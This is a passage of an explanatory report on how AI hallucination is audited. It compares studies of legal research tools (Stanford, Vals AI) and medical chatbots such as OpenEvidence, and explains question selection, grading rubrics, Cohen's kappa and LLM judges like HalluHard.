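The first version of the audit did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters was selling the product to law firms but had not made it generally available to researchers, and refused three requests for access from the team. The researchers instead tested another Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, which answered 18% of the questions accurately, compared with 65% for Lexis+ AI.

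Critics objected that the study compared unlike products, according to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). Thomson Reuters made the same complaint in a statement that appears in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). It said that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for research into primary law (statutes and court decisions) and that Westlaw's tool was the right one to use. That is a fair criticism of the comparison, and Ask Practical Law AI scored low partly because of its limited library. But Thomson Reuters had itself kept Westlaw's tool out of the test, and Magesh and colleagues note that the company marketed Practical Law as a way to get accurate answers in all major practice areas.

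LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) recounts that Thomson Reuters granted access to Westlaw's tool shortly after the first version of the study came out. The company had asked for this fairer comparison, and the team ran the questions between 23 and 27 May. Westlaw's tool gave about twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but also about twice as many hallucinated ones.

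### What the vendors said about the results

Mike Dahn, who heads product management for Westlaw, replied on Legal Current that the company's internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". He suggested that the audit had found more errors because it included types of questions that users rarely or never ask the product. He also conceded that the product could be more explicit about its limitations.

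The most obviously unusual questions in the audit do not explain Westlaw's result, though Dahn may be right that customers ask easier ones. Few lawyers would ask about stolen sunlight, and they have simpler ways to look up the year of a case, but Westlaw's tool hallucinated less on these two types of question, false premises and factual recall, than on any other. Without them, its rate rises from 33% to 37%. For the rate among customers to be 10%, the remaining 150 questions would have to be much harder than the ones customers ask, and only Thomson Reuters has the records to show that.

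In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (August 2024), Dahn proposed saying "errors" or "inaccuracies", because many people take "hallucination" to mean only a fabrication. He also complained that nobody had discussed how much harm the errors do, or how useful an answer can be despite containing one. The audit doesn't measure either, because it grades a trivial slip the same as a holding reported backwards. Asgari and colleagues, by contrast, separated major from minor errors in medical notes. Some of Westlaw's errors were serious. In four of the ten examples that Magesh and colleagues printed, the tool reported the opposite of what the court had held. But they chose those examples to illustrate the problem, so the proportion doesn't show how common such errors are.

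Jeff Pfeifer, LexisNexis's chief product officer for the US and several other countries, told Legal Dive that the researchers had not contacted the company and that its own data suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination". But the company also used the first version of the audit as advertising. Its post *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* pointed out that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Ask Practical Law AI. Lexis+ AI's rate is about one and a half times that of Westlaw's own tool.

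The vendors' lower figures and the audit's higher ones could all be correct, because Magesh and colleagues chose challenging questions on purpose and were not trying to estimate the rate in ordinary use. They chose such questions because lawyers need research most when the law is disputed or changing. The audit found a substantial number of hallucinations on reasonable questions, which is enough to refute a claim that a product avoids them.

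Estimating the everyday error rate would require a sample of the questions that lawyers type into the tools. Only the vendors have those questions, and the mix may change as lawyers learn what the tools are good for. For instance, lawyers who read that a product is unreliable on recent case law may stop using it for that. Its everyday error rate would then fall without any improvement in the product.

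A vendor could settle the matter by publishing a random sample of real questions, with clients' details removed, along with the answers and grades. Neither company offered this in its statement. Daniel Ho, the audit's senior author, told Lerner, a Law360 Pulse reporter, that academics should not have to substantiate such claims and that companies are responsible for providing evidence.

### How far the results apply now

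The audit describes products as they were between March and May 2024. Magesh and colleagues noticed answers changing during testing, particularly those of Lexis+ AI. Asking the same question twice can also produce different answers. Repeating the audit would show whether the products have improved, but vendors receive every question that auditors type into their systems and could correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying problem. The researchers have therefore kept a random half of their dataset private for future tests.

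LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the audit with caution, since the flaws it describes seem to belong to older versions of the tools. That is sensible advice about the exact percentages, but newer versions may still make errors. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) mentions a court decision of 3 April 2026 that found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025.

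### The Vals AI test of 2025

Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, ran a newer test. Its first report on legal AI, in February 2025, covered four vendors, including Thomson Reuters, and tasks such as summarizing documents and extracting information from them, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The company left legal research for a separate report in October, *VLAIR* (2025). That report tested three specialized products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and ChatGPT with web search.

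Large law firms, including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith, supplied 200 questions typical of everyday practice, with reference answers. Vals AI later dropped one question because of a wording mistake. It collected the products' answers in July 2025, mostly through APIs. Each question specified where to look, for example in federal case law, which may have made sources easier to find than usual. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

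Vals AI also had practising lawyers answer the same questions as the AI products, without using generative AI. The Stanford team compared the products only with each other and with GPT-4, so its results cannot show whether a lawyer would have made fewer mistakes. In the Vals AI test, the lawyers scored 69% overall and the AI products scored between 74% and 78%. The products beat the lawyers on three quarters of the questions, by 31 percentage points on average. When the lawyers won, their average margin was 9 points.

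Some of the lawyers' advantage came from knowing how their clients talk. One question asked about remedies under California law when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognised that this was about selling securities and got full marks. Some of the AI products took it for a question about real estate, and their scores ranged from 3% to 80%. The products also scored 14 points lower on average when a question involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT did not.

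Vals AI's grading rewarded completeness, which worked against the lawyers. Asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organizations, the lawyers gave a short answer with little about the exceptions and scored 18%. The AI products explained the exceptions at length and scored between 80% and 100%. A long answer has more chances to include what Vals AI's reference answer requires and loses very little for verbosity, whereas under the Stanford rule it has more chances to fail. Part of the products' lead over the lawyers may therefore come from grading that favors thorough answers.

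### An accuracy score is not an error rate

The specialized products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT 80%, but this does not mean that about 20% of their answers contained a hallucination. Vals AI graded accuracy on a four-point scale:

| Points | What the answer is like |
|---|---|
| 3 | Correct, with only minor omissions |
| 2 | Right conclusion, but with minor errors or omissions |
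| 1 | Broadly correct, but with errors or omissions serious enough to make it unreliable |
| 0 | Wrong, or no answer |

A product that averages 80% of the available points could have earned full marks on 80 answers in 100 and nothing on the other 20. It could also have earned full marks on only 40 and two of three points on each of the other 60, since 40 + 60 × ⅔ = 80. There are 20 flawed answers in the first case and 60 in the second, although some of those may only have left something out. The answer about dying declarations could plausibly have earned two of the three points for accuracy, yet the Stanford audit counted it as a hallucination, just like a completely invented rule.

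Vals AI's citation score graded how relevant and authoritative the sources were. It isn't a rate of misgrounded answers, because an answer could lose points for a missing citation as well as for a wrong one. The specialized products beat ChatGPT by 6 points on average, which suggests that their databases help find good sources, even though they made almost no difference to accuracy.

The biggest limitation is that all the market leaders were missing, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* observed. Vals AI had issued an open call and invited the most widely used vendors, but it tests products only with their makers' approval and lets vendors withdraw before publication. At least one major vendor took the test and then did not want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Companies with poor results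 have the most reason to withdraw, so the published scores probably make legal AI as a whole look better than it is. A law firm also cannot use them to learn how often the current versions of Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool are wrong.

Vals AI discloses a customer relationship with at least one participant. Magesh and colleagues argue that credible tests need to be led by professional organizations or third parties with no incentive to compromise them. They cite the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency that runs a testing programme for face recognition software.

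## Choosing the questions: why audits of medical AI disagree

OpenEvidence is a chatbot for doctors that uses RAG to answer clinical questions from medical literature. It is free for verified clinicians in the United States and carries advertising. Investors value the company that owns it at $12 billion. In June and July 2026, three research teams published comparisons of OpenEvidence with general-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini. OpenEvidence lost the first comparison and did better than the general models in the other two.

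*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) came from NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. It appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026, six months after an early version was posted. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used questions that OpenEvidence supplied. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) built a test around consultations at Stanford and added OpenEvidence's full results in a July 2026 update.

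| | NYU study | Feng and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 exam questions, 500 prompts from OpenAI's HealthBench, 100 queries by NYU clinicians | 620 questions by OpenEvidence users, 187 from HealthBench | 100 requests for specialist advice, each in 11 versions |
| Graders | An answer key, three language models, 12 clinicians | 149 doctors | A language model applying the ratings of 29 doctors |
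| Outcome | Correct answers, points and marks | Which of two answers doctors preferred | Cases with potential for severe harm |
| Result | OpenEvidence behind all three general models | OpenEvidence ahead of all three general models | 2.9–5.4% for four clinical tools, 8.9–24.6% for general models |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Website, by hand | API | API |

### Exam questions and a hospital's own queries

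Vishwanath and colleagues began with public test questions. Half came from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and half from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI published with doctors' criteria for grading the replies. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all scored higher than OpenEvidence and its competitor from Wolters Kluwer, UpToDate Expert AI, although Claude's lead on the exam questions was small enough to be due to chance.

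The journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) shows that its reviewers were not satisfied. One pointed out that the public questions might have been in the general models' training data, and objected that OpenAI had made HealthBench as well as the grader and one of the top-scoring models. The editors asked for a blinded evaluation by clinicians.

The NYU team then sampled 100 queries that clinicians had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT while working. Three clinicians from a group of twelve marked each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it. The team also switched to newer general models, had a panel of three language models grade the HealthBench answers, and added Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The exam and HealthBench scores below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose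 AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and the marks for the NYU queries come from the *Peer Review File*.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | NYU queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
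| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500. The gap on the NYU queries is more convincing, because all 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

These marks are weak evidence about hallucination, which the clinicians recorded separately by flagging answers. The systems did not differ significantly in how often they hallucinated, but the test had little chance of detecting a difference. Its statistic was 5.00, the value that one flagged answer out of 600 would produce, as would four flagged answers on different questions if one system had two and two others had one each, so flags were probably very rare. The NYU team also did not assess citations, so misgrounded answers could easily have gone unflagged.

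Some clinicians left notes explaining why they gave low marks, and the team labelled 101 of these notes by type of error. A note could have more than one label, and there were 153 labels in total. Of these, 55 were for incomplete content, 33 for missing safety information, 20 for factual errors and 4 for hallucinations or unsupported claims. OpenEvidence received 52 labels, far more than any other system, but only 4 were for factual errors, compared with 3 each for GPT-5.2 and Claude. It also received 13 of the 18 labels for disorganised answers, and its average mark for clarity was only 2.84. The notes were optional, so these counts are not error rates, but they suggest that OpenEvidence lost mostly because its answers were incomplete and hard to follow.

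### Were the answers in the training data?

A model trained on a test question and its answer can repeat the answer without being able to solve similar problems. Researchers call this contamination, and it was OpenEvidence's main objection to the NYU study. Daniel Nadler, the company's founder, told STAT News that the general models had the test questions and answers in their training data, whereas OpenEvidence had chosen not to train on them (Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*). Yet the company has used exam results in its own advertising, announcing that its AI had scored 100% on the US licensing exam. Vishwanath and colleagues compared that claim with the 89.6% they measured on similar questions.

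The NYU team replied that nobody had published the 100 clinician queries, so no model could have memorised them, and that the general models still came out ahead. This is a good answer to the charge that contamination produced the ranking, but it doesn't show that the HealthBench scores are free of contamination. GPT-5.2 led OpenEvidence by 25 points out of 100 on HealthBench, but by only 0.30 on the NYU queries, where the marks span three points. The scales are too different for an exact comparison, but the private queries give less reason to expect a large gap between the two models.

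The public questions had another, less noticed problem. The team collected the clinical tools' answers to them in autumn 2025 and the published answers from the general models in February 2026, so the general models had three to five extra months to improve before those two tests. All the systems answered the NYU queries in February.

A reviewer also objected that the team had typed questions into the clinical tools' websites but reached the general models through APIs. A website can add hidden instructions or cut answers short. The team said that the clinical tools offered no public API and that doctors use the websites anyway. Wu and colleagues later tested several clinical products both ways, and every product did worse when questions were typed into its website. They ran the two sets of tests weeks apart, so product updates may explain part of the difference.

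OpenEvidence also complained that the NYU team had not explained how it selected the 100 queries. The researchers published their marking scheme and some sample questions, but not the full set. Withholding the rest keeps them out of training data, but prevents outsiders from checking whether the 100 queries were a fair sample.

### Questions from OpenEvidence's own users

Three days after the NYU study appeared, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison, according to Palmer. Feng and colleagues posted their comparison less than two weeks later. The company drew 100 questions in each of 36 specialties from those US doctors had submitted between 7 and 14 June. Half concerned individual patients. The sample left out follow-up questions and requests to translate or summarise documents, and a language model lightly reworded the rest to protect privacy. One doctor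 had asked what size distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a pulmonary mass, and another had asked how soon after delivery to recheck blood sugar in a patient with prediabetes.

Doctors in the relevant specialty saw two answers side by side and chose the better one, or called them about equal, on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. Feng and colleagues then calculated a "win difference" for each system:

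win difference = (comparisons won − comparisons lost) ÷ all comparisons

For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1% and GPT-5.5 −21.1%. OpenEvidence also led on the other four measures.

A win difference measures how much more often doctors preferred one tool's answers to another's, not how often those answers were wrong. Doctors rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of their comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, and they saw no difference in about 40%. In any of these comparisons, both answers could have been correct or both could have contained a hallucination. Many of the preferences were also mild. If only "much better" counts as a win, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy falls from 24.7% to 9.6%.

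Accuracy scores also varied with answer length. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and its accuracy score was −23.2% in those, compared with +2.1% when its answer was longer. Longer answers may be more accurate, but doctors may also have given credit for the extra detail without checking it. Half of the comparisons took them about two minutes or less, which is not long to verify two medical answers. In the main analysis, they also judged source quality without seeing the citations, so they had to rely on any descriptions of the sources in the text. OpenEvidence had its largest lead, 38.8%, on source quality.

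OpenEvidence helped design the data collection, emailed 12,000 doctors and paid those who took part. Only 149 of them, or 1.2%, completed the evaluation. The researchers, none of whom works for the company, fixed their statistical methods in advance, and Feng ran the analysis without knowing which system was which. They also published all the questions, answers and ratings, so other doctors can grade the same answers to check the result.

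About half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts and could have recognised its style even with the name hidden. They preferred it more strongly, giving it an accuracy score of +33.8%, compared with +22.6% from the other graders. Familiarity may explain part of the lead but is unlikely to explain all of it.

The source of the questions is harder to correct for, because doctors choose which tool to ask. Adam Rodman, a physician and a senior author on the NOHARM study, told Spichak in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and takes tricky cases to a general model. If many doctors do this, each tool's records will mostly contain questions that its users think it handles well. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this could have favoured OpenEvidence. The NYU queries came from users of a GPT model, so the same habit could have favoured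 GPT there.

Eric Oermann, the NYU study's senior author, offered a different explanation. He told Palmer that NYU's doctors asked short questions, whereas those in Feng's study were far longer. The 20 questions that Feng and colleagues printed as a random sample don't fit his explanation well. Each is a single sentence or phrase of at most 30 words.

### The same test, opposite results

The choice of questions cannot explain the whole disagreement, because both teams also used HealthBench. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored far below the general models on it. When Feng and colleagues showed doctors answers to 187 HealthBench questions, the doctors again preferred OpenEvidence, which scored +14.1% for accuracy, while all three general models scored below zero.

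The two teams drew different samples from HealthBench, but their studies also differed in several other ways. The NYU team used OpenEvidence's website in autumn 2025, while Feng and colleagues used its API in June 2026. Most of the general models in Feng's study were also newer. In the NYU study, language models checked each answer against OpenAI's criteria, while Feng's doctors said which answer they preferred. Any of these differences might have reversed the ranking, and the published results are not enough to separate their effects.

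OpenEvidence's lead was smaller on HealthBench than on its own users' questions, as one would expect if its users' questions favoured it. But the margin of error puts the HealthBench figure anywhere from about 3% to 25%, so the difference may be due to chance.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the type of question matters. It tested ten systems on two kinds of clinical problem and scored the answers against criteria written by doctors. The first kind, 852 short scenarios, stated the clinical question and supplied the facts needed to answer it. The second kind, 365 patient laboratory reports with little context, required the system to work out what was wrong. OpenEvidence ranked seventh on the scenarios but first on the laboratory reports, while Qwen3.8-Max, a general model, fell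 from third to ninth.

The two sets also had different marking criteria, and all the material was in Chinese, so the exact ranks may not carry over to American doctors' questions. Even so, a buyer who saw only one of the two rankings would misjudge OpenEvidence. Zhao and colleagues used OpenEvidence through its website, so testing OpenEvidence that way does not always put it at a disadvantage.

### Cases that doctors sent to specialists

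The NOHARM test avoids the problem of users choosing their tool, because doctors wrote the original questions for human specialists. A primary care doctor at Stanford who is unsure about a patient can send a specialist a written request for advice. Wu and colleagues selected 100 of 4,356 such exchanges, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered details to protect the patients. In 61% of cases, the specialist reviewers also adjusted the recommended care or added missing information. The team then made ten more versions of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100.

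In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the dose more slowly, with other drugs beforehand to reduce the risk. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one. Its main fault is dangerous advice, which an auditor looking for invented facts could miss.

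To grade such answers, the team compiled 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in the 100 cases, such as ordering a test or stopping a drug. Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or above is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or below is an error of commission. An error is severe only if all three doctors rated the omitted action 9 or the recommended action 1. A language model then compared each system's answer with the list.

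The four clinical tools were OpenEvidence and products from Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. They made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases. The differences among the four clinical tools were small enough to be due to chance, but Palmer notes that Doximity still advertised that it had beaten OpenEvidence.

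More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are not hallucinations. If that share holds for the worst general model, it gave severely harmful advice in roughly 5% of cases at most, and even harmful advice need not contain a false statement. The language model that graded the answers often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the missing actions were counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The 24.6% is therefore the share of cases in which a doctor who treated the answer as a complete plan might seriously harm the patient. Wu and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates of harm in real care.

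Some of the clinical tools' advantage may come from how their makers set them up. When the researchers told the systems to give complete recommendations, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse, probably because the clinical tools already had suitable instructions built in. The clinical tools stayed ahead, but a general model may not give a doctor the whole plan unless instructed to.

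To check for contamination, Wu and colleagues published 30% of the cases and kept the other 70% private, then made two models memorise the published ones. Both models scored almost perfectly on the published cases and much lower on the private ones. None of the systems in the main comparison showed such a gap, so they had probably not memorised the answers. The check would not catch every kind of preparation. For example, a company that read the published marking scheme and taught its product to list more follow-up steps would probably improve on both sets.

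The vendors had some influence over who took part. Wu and colleagues first tested clinical products by hand and showed each company its own results. They then published sample cases and their marking scheme, partly to persuade more companies to give them API access. UpToDate Expert AI is missing from the results. The 2.9% to 5.4% range therefore covers companies that agreed to the test, some of which already had an idea of how they would do.

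### Who stood to gain

OpenEvidence accused the NYU team of an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said NYU had asked for access to its API to build a competing product, and that the study "coincidentally appeared" after OpenEvidence refused. It also asked *Nature Medicine* for a retraction and a public apology, according to Spichak. Oermann replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests under the journal's rules and stood by the study.

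In the early version, Oermann discloses consulting for Google, whose Gemini model came first on two of the three question sets. The US National Cancer Institute, the W.M. Keck Foundation and the Korean government funded the NYU researchers. A Stanford seed grant and US government research grants supported the NOHARM work, and several of its authors consult for Google or Google DeepMind. Google's models did worse than the clinical tools in that test, so any bias in Google's favour did not put them ahead.

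Graders who don't know which system wrote an answer cannot easily favour a sponsor, but the study's designers still choose the questions and what to grade. The NYU team graded clarity, on which OpenEvidence did worst, but did not grade sources. Feng and colleagues graded source quality and verifiability, where OpenEvidence was strong, but had no separate measure of clarity. Doctors could reasonably want all of these, so the choices need not have been biased, but they probably affected the size of each result.

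### Questions written to provoke bad answers

A study published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026 reported a much more alarming figure for consumer chatbots. In February 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 health questions each. Two experts in each subject judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*.

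The researchers chose cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance because misinformation is common in these fields, and they wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or harmful advice. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* explains that an answer counted as problematic if an ordinary person who followed it without professional advice could plausibly receive ineffective treatment or come to harm. An answer could also lose marks for giving unscientific claims the same weight as scientific ones. Problematic answers are therefore a broader category than hallucinations. The researchers also found fabricated references, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list.

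Question wording made a large difference even within this deliberately difficult set. Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 were replies to open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, and 9 were replies to closed questions, which often had one correct answer. A different mix of the two types would have changed the headline figure for the same chatbots.

The researchers acknowledge that their approach may have overstated how common problematic answers are. Patients don't usually try to trick a chatbot, though some ask leading questions because they already believe something false. Trick questions also don't always produce more errors, as Westlaw's results on false premises showed. Estimating how often patients get bad advice would require testing current models on patients' own questions, since the models in this study date from early 2025.

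### Which questions to use

Exam questions take little work to grade and have agreed answers, but they are now too easy for the best systems. Zhao and colleagues included 319 multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines, and all ten systems got between 311 and 318 right. A system that failed such a test would be a poor choice for a hospital, but passing is almost no evidence that a system can write a reliable answer about a particular patient.

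Real queries are better for that purpose, provided they come from the people who will use the product. A hospital whose doctors use both OpenEvidence and GPT could take 200 recent questions from each tool's records, run all 400 through both tools, and report the results for each set separately. If one product did better on both sets, its lead could not be due to doctors sending it the questions that suit it. If each did better on the questions from its own records, the hospital would have a good reason to keep both. Neither the NYU team nor Feng and colleagues made this comparison.

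Routine queries contain few dangerous cases, so even a large sample may include few of the errors that matter most. Difficult consultations and stress tests find those errors with far fewer questions. They can also show developers what to fix but, like the Stanford audit's legal questions, they do not measure the error rate in everyday use.

All of these question sets could support an audit of hallucinations, but in the three comparisons of OpenEvidence, no team checked whether the cited sources supported its answers, as the Stanford audit did for legal tools. Feng and colleagues asked doctors which answer had better sources, and the other two teams did not grade citations. OpenEvidence's main selling point is that it answers from medical literature, but none of these studies measured how often it misreports that literature.

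## Judging the answers: experts, disagreement and automated judges

An auditor with an answer and its cited source side by side may still struggle to decide whether the source supports the answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that cited a 2006 book by the psychologist Carol Dweck when advising teachers on how to help struggling students. The model suggested asking guiding questions and gave examples for a physics class, such as "What principle applies here?" Dweck does recommend teaching students strategies, but those questions are not in her book. One automated grader rejected the claim for that reason. Another automated grader and the human graders accepted it as a fair paraphrase with examples added.

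### Rubrics, blinding and second opinions

A rubric, the set of written rules that graders follow, has to settle such cases in advance. Under the HalluHard rubric, a claim fails if any part of it goes beyond the source. The rubric is just as strict about references, and the automated grader rejected one because it gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645.

These rules can change a result more than the choice of product does. Nearly half of the biomedical citations in *OpenBioRQ* supported their claims only in part, so the error rate would be 15.9% if graders accepted partial support and 62.6% if they counted it as an error.

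Graders should not know which product wrote an answer, because they may favour one they like or pay for. Even with the name removed, length, layout and phrasing can still reveal the product, as they may have for the doctors in Feng's study who already used OpenEvidence. Graders should also work without seeing each other's marks. The fourth grader in the Stanford audit worked this way, so any agreement with the other graders had to come from the written rules and the answers.

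When two graders disagree, someone has to settle the matter. Asgari and colleagues gave the decision to a senior clinician. An audit could also count an error only if both graders found it, or if either did. Suppose two lawyers grade the same 100 answers:

| | Second lawyer: hallucinated | Second lawyer: not hallucinated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lawyer: hallucinated | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| First lawyer: not hallucinated | 10 | 70 | 80 |
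| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The hallucination rate is 15% if both lawyers have to agree that an answer contains a hallucination, and 30% if one lawyer's judgment is enough. If a third lawyer decides the 15 disputed answers, the rate will fall somewhere between those figures.

### Cohen's kappa

The two lawyers agree on 85 answers out of 100, but they would agree on many even if they graded at random, because both label most answers "not hallucinated". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

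κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the lawyers handed out their labels at random, in the same proportions as before, both would say "hallucinated" for 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of answers and "not hallucinated" for 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. Chance agreement is therefore 65%, and

κ = (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

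The Stanford graders had almost the same raw agreement as the lawyers, 85.4%, but a kappa of 0.77, which implies a chance agreement of about 37%. That is lower than the lawyers' chance agreement because the Stanford graders chose among three labels and used all of them often. Since they were less likely to agree by luck, their raw agreement is better evidence that the rules were clear.

That evidence comes from 48 answers, though, and 41 matches out of 48 is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 73% to 93%. Grading mistakes distort the published hallucination rates only when a grader is too strict more often than too lenient, or the reverse. Otherwise the mistakes largely cancel in the total, so seven disagreements don't mean that the rates are off by 15 percentage points.

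Kappa can also be low when graders agree on most answers. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to a question about completeness in only 11.8% of cases. Their kappa was 0.411, which at that frequency implies raw agreement of about 88%. Gwet's AC1, a statistic that depends less on how common each label is, was 0.846 on the same answers. Hallucinations are also rare in a good product, so an audit of such a product may report a low kappa even if its graders hardly ever disagree. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw percentage agreement alongside kappa for this reason, though the full table of counts would be better still.

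### Errors that every grader misses

Kappa measures how much graders agree, not whether they are right. Suppose both lawyers confirm that every cited case exists but don't have time to read the opinions, and 12 of the 70 answers they both passed report a holding backwards, as Westlaw's tool did with *Robers*. Kappa is still 0.57, and no method of settling disagreements will catch those 12 errors, because both lawyers passed the answers.

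In HalluHard, two postgraduate students separately listed the checkable claims in ten replies, and 120 claims appeared on both lists. Software doing the same task found three valid claims that both students had missed.

Shared mistakes can even make graders look better. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that errors which cluster can raise Cronbach's alpha, another common measure of consistency. To learn how often graders pass a bad answer, an auditor needs some answers whose correct grade is known. One way is to plant errors, as Liu and colleagues did in legal briefs, and count how many the graders find. The result applies only to the kind of error planted, so graders who catch every invented case may still miss most of the misread ones.

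### Language models as graders

The Stanford team graded answers by hand because they considered AI tools unsuitable for checking themselves in a field where answers depend on what the authorities say. Most larger studies use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's answers.

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, an automated system that tests whether the sources chatbots cite support their medical statements. The team ran seven models on 800 questions and checked 58,000 pairs of statement and source, far more than a panel of doctors could read. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses were not fully supported.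 The team reports that independent assessments by doctors confirmed these results.

The two figures for GPT-4o also imply that unsupported statements were strongly clustered in some of its responses. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of being unsupported, a response with only five statements would contain at least one 83% of the time, but fewer than half of the actual responses did.

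A statement can be supported by its source and still be bad medical advice. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether the source is adequate, which depends on the study's design, its age and the patients it covered. SourceCheckup tests for support, so a chatbot that accurately reports a weak and outdated study would pass.

### HalluHard, and why content errors outlast reference errors

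HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Some of the legal questions come from the Stanford audit. Another language model generates a follow-up question after each of the first two replies, so the model under test replies three times. Every prompt includes an instruction to cite sources in the text.

For everything except programming, the judge splits a reply into single claims and searches the web up to five times for each. It opens the pages and PDFs it finds, selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant text, and uses GPT-5-mini to check whether the reference is correct and whether it supports the claim. SAFE, an older and widely used judge, uses only the snippets in the search results. It rejected a correct claim about a physics review because the snippets gave only the review's general subject.

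To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues graded replies to 100 of the questions in each of the three cited subjects, and at most five claims per reply. The best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average hallucination rate of 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without search. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* contrasts this with a statement by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that language models no longer hallucinate. But the average is hard to interpret, because it combines a rate per claim in three subjects with a rate per reply in programming, and counts a true statement with a slightly wrong citation as a hallucination. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

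The comparison between references and content is more informative. The instructions that Fan and colleagues printed for the judge fail a claim's content automatically if its reference fails, so the published content rates include the bad references. Subtracting those leaves the claims that cite a correct reference for something it does not support. These are the results for research questions, as shares of all claims:

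| System | Wrong reference | Correct reference, unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with web search | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 7.0% | 22.5% |

Web search cut GPT-5.2's wrong references by more than three quarters, but the share of all claims that misreported a correct reference hardly changed. The model still became somewhat better at reporting what its references said. Many more of its claims now had a correct reference, and the unsupported share of those claims fell from 64% to 48%.

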